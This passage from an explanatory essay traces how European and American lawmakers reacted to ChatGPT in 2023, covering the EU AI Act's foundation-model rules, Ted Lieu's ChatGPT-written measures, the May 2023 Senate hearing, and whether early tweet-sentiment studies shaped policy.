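Members of the Parliament openly linked their changes to recent AI products. In February 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying programs that write human-sounding text without human review as high-risk. They later replaced this proposal with the rules for foundation models. In April they and ten colleagues published a reply to the open letter. They found some of its statements too alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules designed specifically for foundation models. They pointed to the sudden arrival of powerful AI and how many people could now use it. When the Parliament voted in June, it named ChatGPT in its press release as an example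 of what the rules would cover.

These statements are good evidence that lawmakers reacted to the technology and how fast it was spreading. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the law, argued similarly in February that ChatGPT showed both the opportunities and the risks of AI, and therefore the need for solid rules. None of them argued that people disliked ChatGPT. Its popularity was part of the reason to regulate it, because a fault matters more in a program with 100 million users than in one that hardly anyone has tried.

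Comparing the two texts probably overstates ChatGPT's effect, however. Parliament might have gone further than the Council even without ChatGPT, because it often wants stricter rules than national governments do and some of its members had proposed rules for general-purpose AI in 2022. The change of approach between February and June is better evidence, since it happened within one institution while its members were discussing ChatGPT.

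In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy disagreed with Parliament, arguing that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, at least at first. Italy's government took this position even though the country's own regulator had restricted ChatGPT. In December negotiators agreed on a compromise that set basic duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

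The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models put on the market before that date. Under the law as adopted, the Commission can fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover from August 2026. In May 2026, Parliament and the Council reached a political deal to change other parts of the law, mainly affecting industrial AI and products already covered by other safety laws, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026). The firm describes the deal as the first real political admission that the original law had caused major practical problems.

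### Congress tries ChatGPT

American legislators first responded by using ChatGPT to make a point about it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a degree in computer science, published an article in the *New York Times* on 23 January 2023. It opened with a paragraph about killer robots and cyberattacks, and Lieu then revealed that ChatGPT had written that paragraph in a few seconds. He said he was excited by AI but also "freaked out" by it, especially if it was left unregulated. He wanted a federal agency for AI, but first he wanted a commission of experts to work out how the agency should operate.

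Three days later Lieu introduced a resolution saying that Congress should focus on AI. ChatGPT had written it from a short instruction, which made it the first measure in Congress written entirely by AI. The resolution would have had no legal force, and the House never voted on it. In June he and several colleagues, including the Republican Ken Buck, proposed a bill to create the commission, but it did not become law.

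The Senate held its best-known early hearing on AI on 16 May 2023. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, began by playing a recording of an imitation of his own voice. Software trained on his speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal asked what would have happened if the voice had endorsed a Ukrainian surrender. He also said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

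Sam Altman of OpenAI testified that the technology could "go quite wrong" and suggested that the government license the most capable models. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses, much like the Commission's original plan for Europe. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the open letter, asked for independent scientists to help judge whether systems were safe.

The demonstrations by Lieu and Blumenthal are strong evidence that ChatGPT's abilities impressed legislators directly. Both had seen it write in their own style and wanted their colleagues to see it too. Their main fears differed from those on Twitter, which were about cheating and wrong answers. Blumenthal worried about impersonation, and his comparison with social media came from Congress's own experience.

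Neither the hearing nor the open letter led to a general federal law on AI, and no leading laboratory announced the pause the letter called for. President Joe Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Did anyone in government use the tweet studies?

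Politicians began talking about AI much more. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. It also counted 88 AI-related bills proposed in the US Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023.

These counts cover AI in general, including facial recognition and weapons, and compare whole years, so they cannot show what ChatGPT or the public reaction to it contributed. A monthly count of speeches that named ChatGPT would be more useful, particularly if researchers also recorded the reason each speaker gave, such as a constituent's complaint, a newspaper story, a poll, the open letter or the speaker's own experiment with the program. Without this information, researchers cannot tell how often politicians who brought up ChatGPT were responding to voters.

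There is no sign that early studies of tweets influenced any of the decisions described here. Stanzione's order, the two European texts and Lieu's resolution cite none of them. This is only weak evidence that the studies had no influence, because legal texts rarely cite research on public opinion, and an official could have read about a study in the news. Advisers' briefing notes and written evidence submitted to committees would be better places to look.

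Sentiment studies also seem unlikely to have helped these officials. A finding that 30% of tweets about ChatGPT were positive has no bearing on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for collecting data. Lists of specific complaints, such as invented references or false statements about real people, would have been more relevant to the Garante, but most early studies reported those in much less detail than the overall tone.
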